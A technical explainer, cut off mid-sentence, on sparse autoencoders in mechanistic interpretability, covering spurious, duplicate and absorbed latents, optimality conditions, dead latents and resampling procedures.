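# Spurious and duplicate features in sparse dictionary learning for interpretability

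## What sparse dictionary learning does and which features count as spurious

Sparse dictionary learning describes each vector in a large collection as a weighted sum of a few entries from one long list, called the dictionary. The method was developed in neuroscience and signal processing, where researchers used it to break natural images into small wavelet-like pieces. Since about 2023 it has been a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a trained neural network computes by examining its internal parts. In this setting, the vectors come from inside the network, and researchers hope that each dictionary entry corresponds to one thing the network represents, such as Hebrew script or the Golden Gate Bridge. But many entries duplicate others or reflect the method more than the network. This matters when researchers treat the dictionary as a list of what the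 network represents.

### Activations, features and superposition

When a network processes an input, each layer produces an activation, a vector with one number per neuron. Single neurons are poor units of explanation because one neuron can respond to unrelated inputs. In the small language model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) examined in *Towards Monosemanticity*, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space of activations. A feature is a property that the network is hypothesized to represent with its own direction. Under this hypothesis, an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present in the input, each scaled by its strength.

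A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition is the representation of more features than dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap. A reading along one direction then picks up part of every feature that overlaps it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example with three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, with strength $t$, readings along the three directions give $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$, and setting the negative readings to zero recovers the feature exactly. If all three are active with equal strength, they sum to zero, and no method can distinguish the activation from that of an empty input. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once. Shi and colleagues also point out that a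 neuron can respond to several features without superposition. If two perpendicular feature directions lie at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap.

### The sparse autoencoder

Classical methods such as principal component analysis return at most one direction per dimension, too few for a layer in superposition. The dictionary has to be longer. The usual way to learn one is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with a single hidden layer that learns to rebuild activations from a few active hidden units. Researchers call these units latents, a word that leaves open whether a given unit matches any feature. For an activation $x$, the encoder computes a code $z$ with one entry per latent, and the decoder turns the code back into an activation:

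$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, usually of length one, the two $b$ terms are constant offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero. In the original version, training minimises the squared error plus an L1 penalty, a cost proportional to the summed sizes of the active latents:

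$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

Bricken and colleagues trained such SAEs on 8 billion activations from a 512-neuron layer, with dictionary widths (numbers of latents) from 512 to 131,072. Finding the sparsest code exactly is computationally intractable in general, so the simple encoder approximates it. Bricken and colleagues also preferred this encoder because a more powerful search might extract features that the network itself cannot access.

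Designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty sets negative values to zero and charges for the size of whatever remains.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest values on each input and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK makes the same selection across a whole batch of inputs, so that $k$ latents are active on average while single inputs may use more or fewer.
- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, passes values above it unchanged, and adds a cost for the number of active latents.

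The choice of activation function affects which features a dictionary can contain. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) work out the region of activation space in which a single latent can be active. With ReLU and JumpReLU, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a latent can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from the rest. With TopK, only the $k$ latents with the largest values are active. This suits concepts that differ in angle, but using the same $k$ for every input amounts to assuming that all concepts occupy the same number of dimensions. Two SAEs of different designs can therefore learn different features from the same activations, even if training went well for both.

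### A worked example

In a small example, a layer has two neurons and its dictionary has three latents, with decoder directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, -0.8)$. The encoder takes the dot product of the layer's activation vector with each direction, subtracts 0.5 and sets negative results to zero. The decoder offset is zero.

For the activation $x = (3, 4)$, the readings are 3, 4 and −1.4. The code is $z = (2.5, 3.5, 0)$, so two latents are active. The reconstruction is $\hat{x} = (2.5, 3.5)$, with a squared error of 0.5. The entries of the code sum to 6, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the L1 penalty is 0.6 and the total loss is 1.1.

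Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors align. It is the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for perpendicular ones, to 1 for identical ones. In this dictionary, it is 0 for $d_1$ and $d_2$, 0.6 for $d_1$ and $d_3$, and −0.8 for $d_2$ and $d_3$.

Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures, and computing it requires more than one activation. If we add a second activation, $(0, 0)$, for which no latent is active and the reconstruction is exact, the mean of the two activations is $(1.5, 2)$. Their squared distances from the mean sum to 12.5, and the squared reconstruction errors sum to 0.5, so the explained variance is $1 - 0.5/12.5 = 0.96$. L0, the average number of latents active per input, is 1.

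### Kinds of unwanted latent

A spurious latent has no distinct counterpart in the structure of the activations or in what the network computes. The simplest example is a dead latent, which never activates on the data checked. Bricken and colleagues saw latents stop activating during training and reinitialized them using inputs that the SAE reconstructed poorly.

Duplicates and fragments are harder to tell apart. A duplicate has nearly the same direction as another latent and is active on the same inputs. A fragment may also share its direction with other latents, but it is active on only part of a feature's inputs. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) models feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace one general latent as the dictionary widens. In its model, the narrower latents all keep the general latent's direction, divide its inputs among themselves without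 overlap, and together contribute exactly what it did. Two latents with a cosine similarity of 1 could therefore be duplicates or fragments, and only the inputs they are active on distinguish the two cases.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a punctuation feature that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks. This leaves no latent for punctuation in general, although that may be the property that matters in the network's computation. Splitting can also be an improvement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes a muddled latent for the word "bank" that splits into one for investment banks and another for river banks.

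Latents can duplicate each other to different degrees. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a training penalty against redundancy, measures how far a second latent has taken over the direction of a feature that a first latent already represents. Complete splitting is at one end of its scale. Partial absorption, in which a general latent doesn't activate in some cases that a narrower latent has taken over, falls between the two ends.

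Pairs of nearly opposite directions are a borderline case. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) note in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that trained dictionaries often contain them because ReLU and TopK allow only positive codes, so an axis with two meaningful signs takes up two latents. The extra latent is wasteful unless the two signs stand for different things.

Composites and blends are latents that combine features. A composite stands for a combination, such as "red triangle", in place of separate latents for "red" and "triangle". A blend mixes features in one direction and is active even when only one of them is present. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) constructs a blend from two perpendicular features that never occur together and a dictionary of two latents. One latent responds to both features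 and reconstructs either one as their average, $(1/2, 1/2)$, while the other latent is dead. The loss is 1, although 0 is attainable, and the gradient is zero, so it does not move training away from this point.

Finally, a latent can describe a genuine pattern in the data that the network does not use. Squared error gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary more, even when those directions have little effect on the network's output. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 case study by Braun and colleagues in which 593 latents of an ordinary SAE clustered around one high-variance direction. Replacing the values along that direction with values from other inputs, at any position after the first token, barely changed the network's output. When Braun and colleagues trained an SAE to preserve the output and the later layers' activations, it had only two latents for that direction.

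### Three standards for calling a latent spurious

Researchers judge these faults by three different standards. The first compares the dictionary with the features that generated the data, and counts a latent as spurious if it matches none of them. Researchers can apply this standard in full only to data they built themselves. The second compares latents with each other and counts a latent as spurious if it repeats another. This requires no knowledge of the true features, but it can't show whether the remaining copy is real. The third tests how a latent affects the network's behaviour. Researchers set the latent to zero (ablation) or push the activation along its direction (steering), and count the latent as spurious if the network's output does not depend on it. These experiments are needed because the inputs that activate a latent only suggest what it represents. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode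 Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues that they leave open how a change to the latent carries through the rest of the network.

A latent can pass by one standard and fail by another. An exact copy of a useful latent matches a real feature and works for steering, but it is redundant. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) documents another case in a toy model with known features, some of which sit in pairs at opposite ends of one axis. A latent along that axis lines up with both features in a pair, apart from the sign. But the encoder passes only positive values, so the latent is inactive whenever one of the two features is present. For that feature, the latent passes the comparison with the true directions but fails ablation, because removing an inactive latent changes nothing. The latent is useless for monitoring that feature but excellent for steering it. Setting the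 latent to a negative value, which the encoder never produces, increased the feature in the output, and this effect was among the most selective in the audit.

Silent matches are not always rare. In an audit reported by Shi and colleagues, 22 features had a matching direction with a cosine similarity above 0.90. The matching latent never activated when the feature was present for 2 of these features in a well-trained dictionary, and for up to 17 in a degraded one.

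Comparing latents with the generating features can also mislead, because a network can itself merge correlated features into one direction, as Shi and colleagues observe. A latent that reproduces the merged direction describes the network correctly but fails to match the generating features. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. If features are only a description, it is unclear what it means for a latent to match a "true feature" of a trained network, and the remaining standards are repetition and behavioural effect.

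### Why reconstruction cannot settle the list

A dictionary can reconstruct the activations accurately without being the right one, as the two-neuron example shows. If we change the third direction to $(0.6, 0.8)$, the activation $(3, 4)$ has two codes with zero error, $(3, 4, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 5)$. Duplicates make this ambiguity worse because two latents that share a direction can split a total of 5 as 5 and 0 or as 3 and 2 without changing the error or the L1 penalty.

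Sparsity removes much of this freedom. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains this with a rotation. If two latents are active on every input, rotating their directions within the plane they span and adjusting the codes to match leaves the error unchanged, so the particular pair means little. If most inputs activate only one of the two, a rotation turns one-latent codes into two-latent codes, so the original pair is sparser. The order of the latents is still arbitrary, and no method that works from reconstruction alone can separate two features that always occur together.

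The spark of a fixed dictionary determines how sparse a code must be to be guaranteed unique. The spark is the smallest number of the dictionary's directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states the classical result that if the spark exceeds $2m$, no activation has two different exact codes with at most $m$ active latents each. In a plane, any three directions are dependent, so the spark is at most 3 and the guarantee covers only codes with one active latent. A single pair of exact duplicates lowers the spark to 2, so the guarantee no longer covers even those codes.

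In practice, the dictionary is not fixed either, because training learns it together with the codes. Tang and colleagues show that when latents outnumber features, the equations for zero error have many solutions, including some that recover no feature. In their example on synthetic data with four known feature directions, the error is close to zero, but the learned directions correspond to none of the four. Even when the dictionary is fixed, accuracy may not determine which latents activate. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, every accurate sparse encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on a non-negligible share of inputs. The proof does not show how often trained dictionaries are of this kind. When different codes give the same error, the sparsity penalty can still favor one of them. Of the two exact codes for $(3, 4)$, it favors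 the composite, which has an L1 sum of 5, compared with 7 for the other.

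## Why the training objective rewards splitting and combining features

The composite code for $(3, 4)$ had the lower L1 sum because of a general property of sparsity penalties, which also causes much of the splitting in wide dictionaries.

### What a composite saves

Suppose a network represents "red" and "triangle" with perpendicular directions of length one, and an input contains both with strength 1. A dictionary with one latent for each feature reconstructs the activation exactly by setting both latents to 1, so the L1 sum is 2 and L0 is 2. A single composite latent whose decoder direction lies halfway between the two also reconstructs the activation exactly. The activation has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the L1 sum falls to about 1.41 and L0 falls to 1. Since the error is zero either way, an L1 penalty and a penalty on the number of active latents both favor the composite. The L1 reduction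 grows with the number of features combined. For nine perpendicular features, each with strength 1, the L1 sum is 9 with separate latents and 3 with one composite.

The composite doesn't make the representation sparser if the "red" and "triangle" latents are active alongside it, so the encoder needs negative weights that turn both off when the features occur together. The composite also uses one of the dictionary's limited latents. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argues that this can leave a rare feature without a latent. In Till's example, the dictionary has three latents, and the layer represents one rare feature and two common ones that often occur together. Two latents represent the common features when they occur alone and the third represents their combination, so none is left for the rare feature.

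Whether this lowers the loss depends on how often the features occur. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and exact reconstruction, each joint occurrence of the common features adds 0.2 to the loss with two latents and 0.14 with the composite, a reduction of about 0.06. When the rare feature occurs alone, it adds 0.1 if a latent represents it and 1 if none does, a difference of 0.9. The composite therefore lowers the total loss once the common pair occurs about 15 times as often as the rare feature, a ratio that is ordinary in text.

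Till doubts that lowering $\lambda$ or widening the dictionary would solve the problem. Lowering $\lambda$ reduces the composite's advantage, but it also weakens the pressure that keeps latents from taking arbitrary directions. A wider dictionary has room for the rare feature, but if the two common features occur in varying proportions, the extra latents can instead represent more combinations of them, such as one for equal strengths and another for a two-to-one ratio.

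An experiment in *Broken Latents*, a post on toy models, supports the second doubt. The data contained four perpendicular features, each present in 20% of inputs independently of the others, and the SAE had eight latents. Ideally, four latents would match the features and the other four would die, but only two died. Of the two surplus latents that survived, one duplicated a correct latent and the other fired for a combination of two features, in place of their separate latents. Those two features occurred together in only 4% of inputs, the rate expected by chance, so composites can arise even when features are uncorrelated.

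Makelov and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, constructed a more extreme case. Their data form two clouds of points in 100 dimensions, centered at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with noise of variance 1 in every dimension. The ideal dictionary for a human reader has two latents, one per cloud. According to Shi and colleagues, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents has a lower combined loss than the best two-latent dictionary for every penalty weight up to about 7 that Makelov and colleagues tried. More data would not change this, because the random dictionary does not depend on the sample.

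The likely reason is the noise. Two latents along $\mu$ and $-\mu$ can adjust the reconstruction only along one line, which leaves an average squared error of at least 99 from the other 99 dimensions. A thousand latents can reconstruct part of that noise. The example therefore shows that the objective can favor hundreds of latents even when the data have two categories and no finer structure, though not how much of the splitting in trained language models has this cause.

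### Nested features

The saving is easiest to obtain when one feature never occurs without another. Every labrador is a dog, so a "labrador" latent and a "dog" latent would always have to be active together on labradors. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, proved that the loss falls if the narrower latent takes over the general one's share of the work. Shi and colleagues set out the arithmetic for a parent feature with direction $p$ and a child feature with direction $c$, perpendicular and of length one. The parent sometimes occurs alone, and the child occurs only with the parent. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, take the following dictionary:

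$$\text{encoder: } p - \delta c,\; c \qquad\qquad \text{decoder: } p,\; c + \delta p$$

When only the parent is present, the code is $(1, 0)$ and the reconstruction is $p$. When both are present, the code is $(1-\delta, 1)$ and the reconstruction is $(1-\delta)p + c + \delta p = p + c$. The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$, but the L1 sum on joint inputs is $2 - \delta$. At $\delta = 0$ each latent matches one feature. The case $\delta = 1$ is feature absorption, where the parent latent is inactive whenever the child is present, and the child latent's decoder direction contains both features.

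The second decoder direction in this family is longer than one, which exaggerates the reduction compared with an SAE whose decoder directions have length one. After rescaling, the sum is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. It still decreases steadily as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1, from 2 to 1.41, which is the value for the red-triangle composite. Shi and colleagues note that the calculation covers only this family of dictionaries, so it doesn't prove that the best dictionary absorbs.

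TopK has no L1 penalty, but it has the same bias. *C²R* proves that, at equal reconstruction, both L1 and TopK favor splitting and absorption over separate latents. Under TopK, splitting and absorption free a place among the $k$ active latents, and another latent can use that place to reduce the error elsewhere.

A strong penalty can also have the opposite result, a general latent that displaces the specific ones. *HiPACE* (2026) compares a code with separate latents for $k$ active children, such as apple, banana and pear, with a code that uses one shared "fruit" direction. If $\alpha$ is the size of the part that distinguishes each child, the shared direction becomes cheaper once the penalty exceeds

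$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

The formula matches a comparison between the penalty the shared latent saves on $k-1$ latents and the error of $\alpha^2$ it adds for each of the $k$ children. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 for two children and approaches 0.25 for many. *HiPACE* also calls this outcome absorption, but here the parent displaces the children, while in the work of Chanin and colleagues a child takes over from the parent.

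### A condition that optimal latents must meet

These calculations compare particular dictionaries, whereas *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that hold at every local optimum, whatever process generated the data. The setting is idealized in that there is no encoder and each input receives the best non-negative code for the dictionary. The loss is the squared error plus $2\lambda$ times the L1 sum, so Dorrell's $\lambda$ is half the penalty weight used so far.

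For two latents $a$ and $b$, the main condition reduces to a simple test. Let $M$ be the largest value that $b$ takes on inputs where $a$ is silent, and let $m$ be the mean of $b$ over all inputs. At an optimum,

$$1 - \cos(d_a, d_b) \le \frac{M}{m}.$$

The left side is 0 for identical directions, 1 for perpendicular ones and 2 for opposite ones. If $b$ is 1 on 2% of inputs and 0 on the rest, $m$ is 0.02. A single input on which $b$ is active without $a$ then gives $M/m = 50$, so the pair meets the condition whatever its directions.

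"Dog" and "labrador" fail. On inputs where the "dog" latent is silent, the "labrador" latent is always silent too, so $M = 0$. The condition then requires a cosine similarity of 1, which would make the two directions identical. At any other angle, a small change to the codes and directions lowers the loss, as increasing $\delta$ did above. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain both latents in nested form, even if the network represents both features. (A pair can also fail if its directions are closely aligned and the two latents are never silent together.)

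Splitting and absorption each remove the nesting. In splitting, latents for labradors, poodles and other breeds replace the "dog" latent, and no two of them are active on the same dog. In absorption, a latent that looks like "dog" remains, but it is inactive on every breed that has its own latent. Dorrell describes absorption as splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others". Both give mutually exclusive latents, which are stable because they meet the condition when their directions are perpendicular and some inputs activate none of them.

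The "dog" latent still isn't clean if "labrador" is left out of the dictionary. By a second condition, a missing feature can remain in the reconstruction error only if, for each latent, the feature varies enough while that latent is inactive. Labradors never appear while "dog" is inactive, so the optimal "dog" direction includes some of the labrador direction, even if the two features are perpendicular.

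### Splitting in the limit of a very wide dictionary

Dorrell also shows that if the dictionary can be as wide as necessary, splitting ends at an optimal dictionary with one latent per datapoint. Suppose an activation is the sum of contributions from two latents with different directions. A single latent that points straight at the activation reconstructs it equally well with a smaller L1 sum, because the straight line to the activation is shorter than the path along the two directions. With unlimited latents, the same replacement is possible for every datapoint. The resulting dictionary is a list of the data and contains no information about shared features.

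Two things reduce the number of latents that this optimum needs. First, datapoints on the same ray from the decoder offset can share a latent, since they differ only in strength. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, and only four latents were active, one for each arm. Points on a single line lie on at most two rays, so two opposite latents are enough. Second, datapoints within a distance $\lambda$ of the offset activate no latents, because the penalty outweighs any gain in accuracy. A stronger penalty therefore enlarges the region that needs no latents. Activations of a language model rarely lie on exactly the same ray, so the optimum still needs a very large number of latents.

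Dorrell's test for whether another latent would still help uses only the reconstruction errors. If the dictionary is locally optimal and

$$\max_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert_2 \le \lambda,$$

where $i$ runs over the datapoints, then no additional latent lowers the loss, and the dictionary is globally optimal. If any error is larger, a new latent aimed at that datapoint lowers the loss. In the earlier notation, a penalty weight of 0.1 means $\lambda = 0.05$. A latent that points at $(3, 4)$, at distance 5 from an offset of zero, then takes the value 4.95 and leaves an error of exactly 0.05.

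The test shows where the objective stops rewarding new latents, which may be far beyond the number of features in the network. A commenter on Till's post concluded that reconstruction and sparsity cannot be what researchers fundamentally want, although optimizing them works reasonably well at practical widths. Other criteria, such as the total length of a description of the data, penalize larger dictionaries as well as longer codes.

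### Checks on GPT-2 and limits of the theory

Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The SAE reconstructs the layer 8 residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output. On about 65,000 tokens of web text like the SAE's training data, about 3,700 latents were active on more than 0.5% of tokens. None of the roughly 14 million ordered pairs of these latents violated the condition. Lowering the threshold to 0.2% of tokens gave 77 million pairs, and none of them violated it either.

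This agreement is weaker than it appears from the numbers, because the condition depends on a maximum. A single token on which the narrower latent is active without the general one can be enough for a pair to pass, so the test can miss pairs that are nested on all but a few tokens. The result rules out strict nesting among the tested latents, in line with the theory's central prediction, but it does not rule out near-nesting.

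The condition fails when the SAE receives data unlike its training data. Dorrell applied the same SAE to other layers and found 146 violating pairs at layer 4, 22 at layer 6, none at layers 7 and 9, and 3 at layer 10. English Wikipedia produced no violating pairs, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. In some cases, a latent responds to foreign phrases inside English text, such as "Le Monde Diplomatique". On French text, this latent is active almost everywhere, so latents for English grammar are active only when this latent is also active. On web text, the same grammar latents are almost always active without it. The nesting in these cases comes from the change of data, and Dorrell proposes the test as a check that takes little compute for whether a dictionary still suits the data it is applied to.

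The theory has three main limits:

- Its conditions are necessary and not sufficient. A dictionary can satisfy them without being optimal, and an optimal dictionary need not match the network's features.
- It describes ideal dictionary learning with an L1 penalty. A real SAE's encoder only approximates the ideal code, and TopK or JumpReLU changes the objective.
- Dorrell checked pairs of latents and a selection of larger sets, although the full condition applies to all latents jointly.

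### Feature absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues discovered absorption in experiments on spelling, then reproduced it in a toy model with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. The researchers then made feature 1 occur only together with feature 0, without changing how often feature 1 occurred. The latent for feature 0 stopped activating whenever feature 1 was present, and the decoder direction of the latent for feature 1 became the sum of both features' directions. The SAE still recovered the other two features, which remained independent.

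In their language model experiments, Chanin and colleagues tested a property with known answers, the first letter of a word. They prompted Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, with a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. They then trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at that word. A linear probe is a simple classifier that also gives a direction for a feature such as "starts with S". Finally, they looked for latents that matched the probes in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for this model, using SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

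One SAE at layer 3 had a latent that seemed to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines the share of its activations that are correct with the share of S-words it detects, was 0.81. But it did not activate on the word "short", which the probe classified correctly and the model could spell. Instead, a latent for the word "short" activated. The cosine similarity between this latent's decoder direction and the probe direction was 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's. But its activation was about five times the main latent's typical activation, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

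An intervention showed that the model used this contribution. Shi and colleagues report that setting the "short" latent to zero lowered the difference between the model's score for the correct letter and its mean score for the other letters by more than 6, while no other latent changed this difference by as much as 0.5. When Chanin and colleagues then removed the probe direction from the latent's decoder direction and repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared. The latent's effect on spelling therefore came only from its small "starts with S" component.

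To count such cases across hundreds of SAEs, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate:

1. Find the latent, or the small group of latents, that best predicts a given first letter.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of these latents are silent.
3. On each such word, estimate how much every active latent contributes to the correct spelling.
4. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe direction and its effect exceeds the second largest by at least 1.0.
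5. Divide the number of absorptions by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

The absorption rate rose with dictionary width and with sparsity, averaging up to about 0.35. Absorption occurred in every SAE the researchers tested, whatever its width or sparsity, including L1 and TopK SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B and L1 SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B. The rise with sparsity is consistent with the training objective, since a stronger limit on active latents increases the benefit of each activation saved. Sparser SAEs also tended to have first-letter latents that were usually right when active but missed many words.

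The rates depend on thresholds that the researchers chose by inspecting examples, and Shi and colleagues note that there is no estimate of false positives. The measure also misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent is only weakened, so Chanin and colleagues think it probably underestimates absorption. It stops working after layer 17, by which point the model has moved the letter information to a later position. All the language model results concern spelling, but Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, found both all-or-nothing and graded absorption in SAEs trained on visual data, so absorption is not limited to letters or text.

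Absorption is a serious problem for anyone who uses a latent as a detector. The inputs that activate the "starts with S" latent most strongly all fit its description, so examining them doesn't reveal the inputs that start with S but fail to activate it. If a latent for deception had the same flaw, it could be inactive even when deception was present.

### When a split reflects the network

Splitting does less damage if the pieces are easy to recognize. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words that begin with lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L". They detected the split by training probes on increasing numbers of latents. The F1 score for the letter L jumped when the probe could use two latents instead of one, while the score for N hardly changed. They didn't consider this split necessarily harmful, because a researcher might want either the letter in general or the two cases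 separately. The commenter on Till's post also preferred too much splitting to too little, since researchers can still trace a computation through split features. Till replied that rare features might then be missing.

A stronger defense is that the network itself makes the finer distinctions. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for "the" in mathematical prose in their 512-latent dictionary. Their 16,384-latent dictionary had one latent for "the" in complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. They suggested that the network contains many fine-grained features, which a narrow dictionary summarizes. Till proposes instead that the network represents "the", "mathematical prose" and "topology" separately and that the SAE combines them. Under either account, widening the dictionary would produce latents with similar directions and more specific meanings, so splitting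 alone is not evidence for one over the other.

Till proposes using arithmetic on feature directions to test whether a split is a product of the SAE. It probably is if the direction for "'the' in mathematical prose" is approximately a weighted sum of the directions for "the" and "mathematical prose", and the same holds for many other groups. If no such sum explains a substantial part of the direction, that would be evidence that the combination is a separate feature. But even if the sum is exact, later layers might respond to the combination as a unit, so the test also needs interventions.

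Interventions are harder to interpret here than they were for "short". One approach removes each latent in turn and measures the average agreement between the resulting changes in the output. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* shows that if later layers respond linearly and in the same way on every input, this similarity cannot exceed the degree to which the two latents are active together. The pieces of a split are never active together, so their similarity is zero even if they share a direction and have identical effects. A low score is therefore not evidence that they have separate roles. A fairer comparison would add each piece's direction to the same inputs.

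The effect of a single latent also varies with context. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* compares how removing the same latent changes the output of Gemma 2 2B in many contexts. In three types of SAE, few latents changed the output in a consistent direction. So if the "topology" and "complex analysis" pieces have different effects, the surrounding text may be the cause. The difference would be evidence for two features if it were larger than the amount each piece's effect varies across contexts, and if it remained after researchers removed the direction the two pieces share.

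Makelov and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which one person gives something to another. The order of the two names matters in this task and has only two possible values, but at least ten latents represented it. Most of these latents were active on small, separate sets of prompts with no recognizable theme. This split looks artificial, and Shi and colleagues found no study that establishes distinct roles for the latents.

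## Features that almost never fire and features that fire too often

Testing whether a split reflects the network takes many interventions. Counting how often each latent is active takes much less work, so it makes a better first check. A latent's activation frequency is the share of tokens on which its value is above zero. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, typical frequencies ran from about one token in a thousand to one in a million. Latents far outside the usual range are suspect.

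Bricken and colleagues plotted the latents' firing frequencies on a logarithmic scale and often found two peaks. In one dictionary the peaks were near $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-7}$. Almost all the latents around the higher-frequency peak seemed interpretable, and almost none around the lower-frequency one did. In wide dictionaries with a strong L1 penalty the two groups overlapped, so frequency alone did not separate them.

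The number of latents counted as dead also depends on the sample. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) classified a latent as dead if it was inactive on 10 million tokens. A latent that is active on average once in that many tokens, a frequency of $10^{-7}$, has about a 37% chance of being counted as dead, even if it correctly represents a very rare feature.

### How a latent dies

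For latent $i$, the encoder first computes a pre-activation $a_i = w_i \cdot (x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_i$, where $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the latent's own encoder weights and offset. With ReLU, the latent's value is $z_i = \max(0, a_i)$. The gradients that training uses to adjust the latent are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}\,\mathbf{1}[a_i > 0]\,(x - b_{\text{dec}}), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_i} = -2 z_i (x - \hat{x}),$$

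where $\mathbf{1}[a_i > 0]$ is 1 if the pre-activation is positive and 0 otherwise. If $a_i$ is negative on every input, both gradients are always zero. The latent's weights then stay where they are, however useful the latent might have become.

A latent that starts out active can reach this state gradually:

1. The latent is active on some inputs, but it reduces the error there by less than its L1 penalty costs.
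2. Each time it is active, training lowers its pre-activation on similar inputs.
3. It is then active on fewer inputs, so training updates it less often.
4. Its pre-activation falls below zero on the last of these inputs, and the gradient vanishes.

A high learning rate can produce dead latents in one large step. Bricken and colleagues also link them to small batches, repetitive data and long training.

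With TopK, a positive pre-activation is still set to zero unless it is among the $k$ largest for that input. A latent that is never among the $k$ largest is always zero and gets no gradient.

Many latents are dead before training starts. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) traced this to activations whose mean is large compared with their variation. Suppose one dimension is close to 1,000 on every input while the others vary by about 1 around zero. A latent with an encoder weight of −0.01 on the first dimension gets −10 from it, and the other dimensions contribute too little to make the total positive, so the latent never fires. A latent with a weight of +0.01 gets +10 instead and fires on every input.

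Simon and colleagues measure the problem by $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert / \lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\mu$ is the mean activation and $\sigma$ is the vector of standard deviations, one per dimension. For random starting weights, they derive the approximate share of dead latents:

$$P_{\text{ReLU}} = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad P_{\text{TopK}} \approx \Phi\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right).$$

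Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $n$ is the dictionary width, and $C$ is about 4.26 when latents are checked on 100,000 inputs. At $\gamma = 1$, the predicted share of dead latents for ReLU is about one in 100,000. At $\gamma = 15$, it rises to 39% for ReLU and is 98% for TopK with $k = 64$ and $n = 8{,}192$. AlphaFold3, a model of protein structure, has a $\gamma$ of about 15, and 98% of the latents in its SAE were dead at the start. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the measured share of dead latents was 0.82 for ReLU and 0.89 for TopK.

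### Resampling and the auxiliary loss

The gradient can't revive a dead latent, so Bricken and colleagues overwrote its weights, a procedure they called resampling:

1. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find the latents that were inactive for the last 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activations.
2. Compute the loss on 819,200 random inputs.
3. For each dead latent, draw one of these inputs with a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
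4. Scale the input to length one and make it the latent's decoder direction.
5. Point the encoder weights the same way, at a fifth of the average length for live latents, and set the latent's encoder offset to zero.
6. Reset the optimizer's stored averages for the changed weights.

The new latent's small encoder weights keep its activity weak, so it disturbs the rest of the dictionary less. Even so, the loss jumped after each resampling, and training diverged when resampling was too frequent.

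Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, gave dead latents a task of their own. Their auxiliary loss, AuxK, works as follows:

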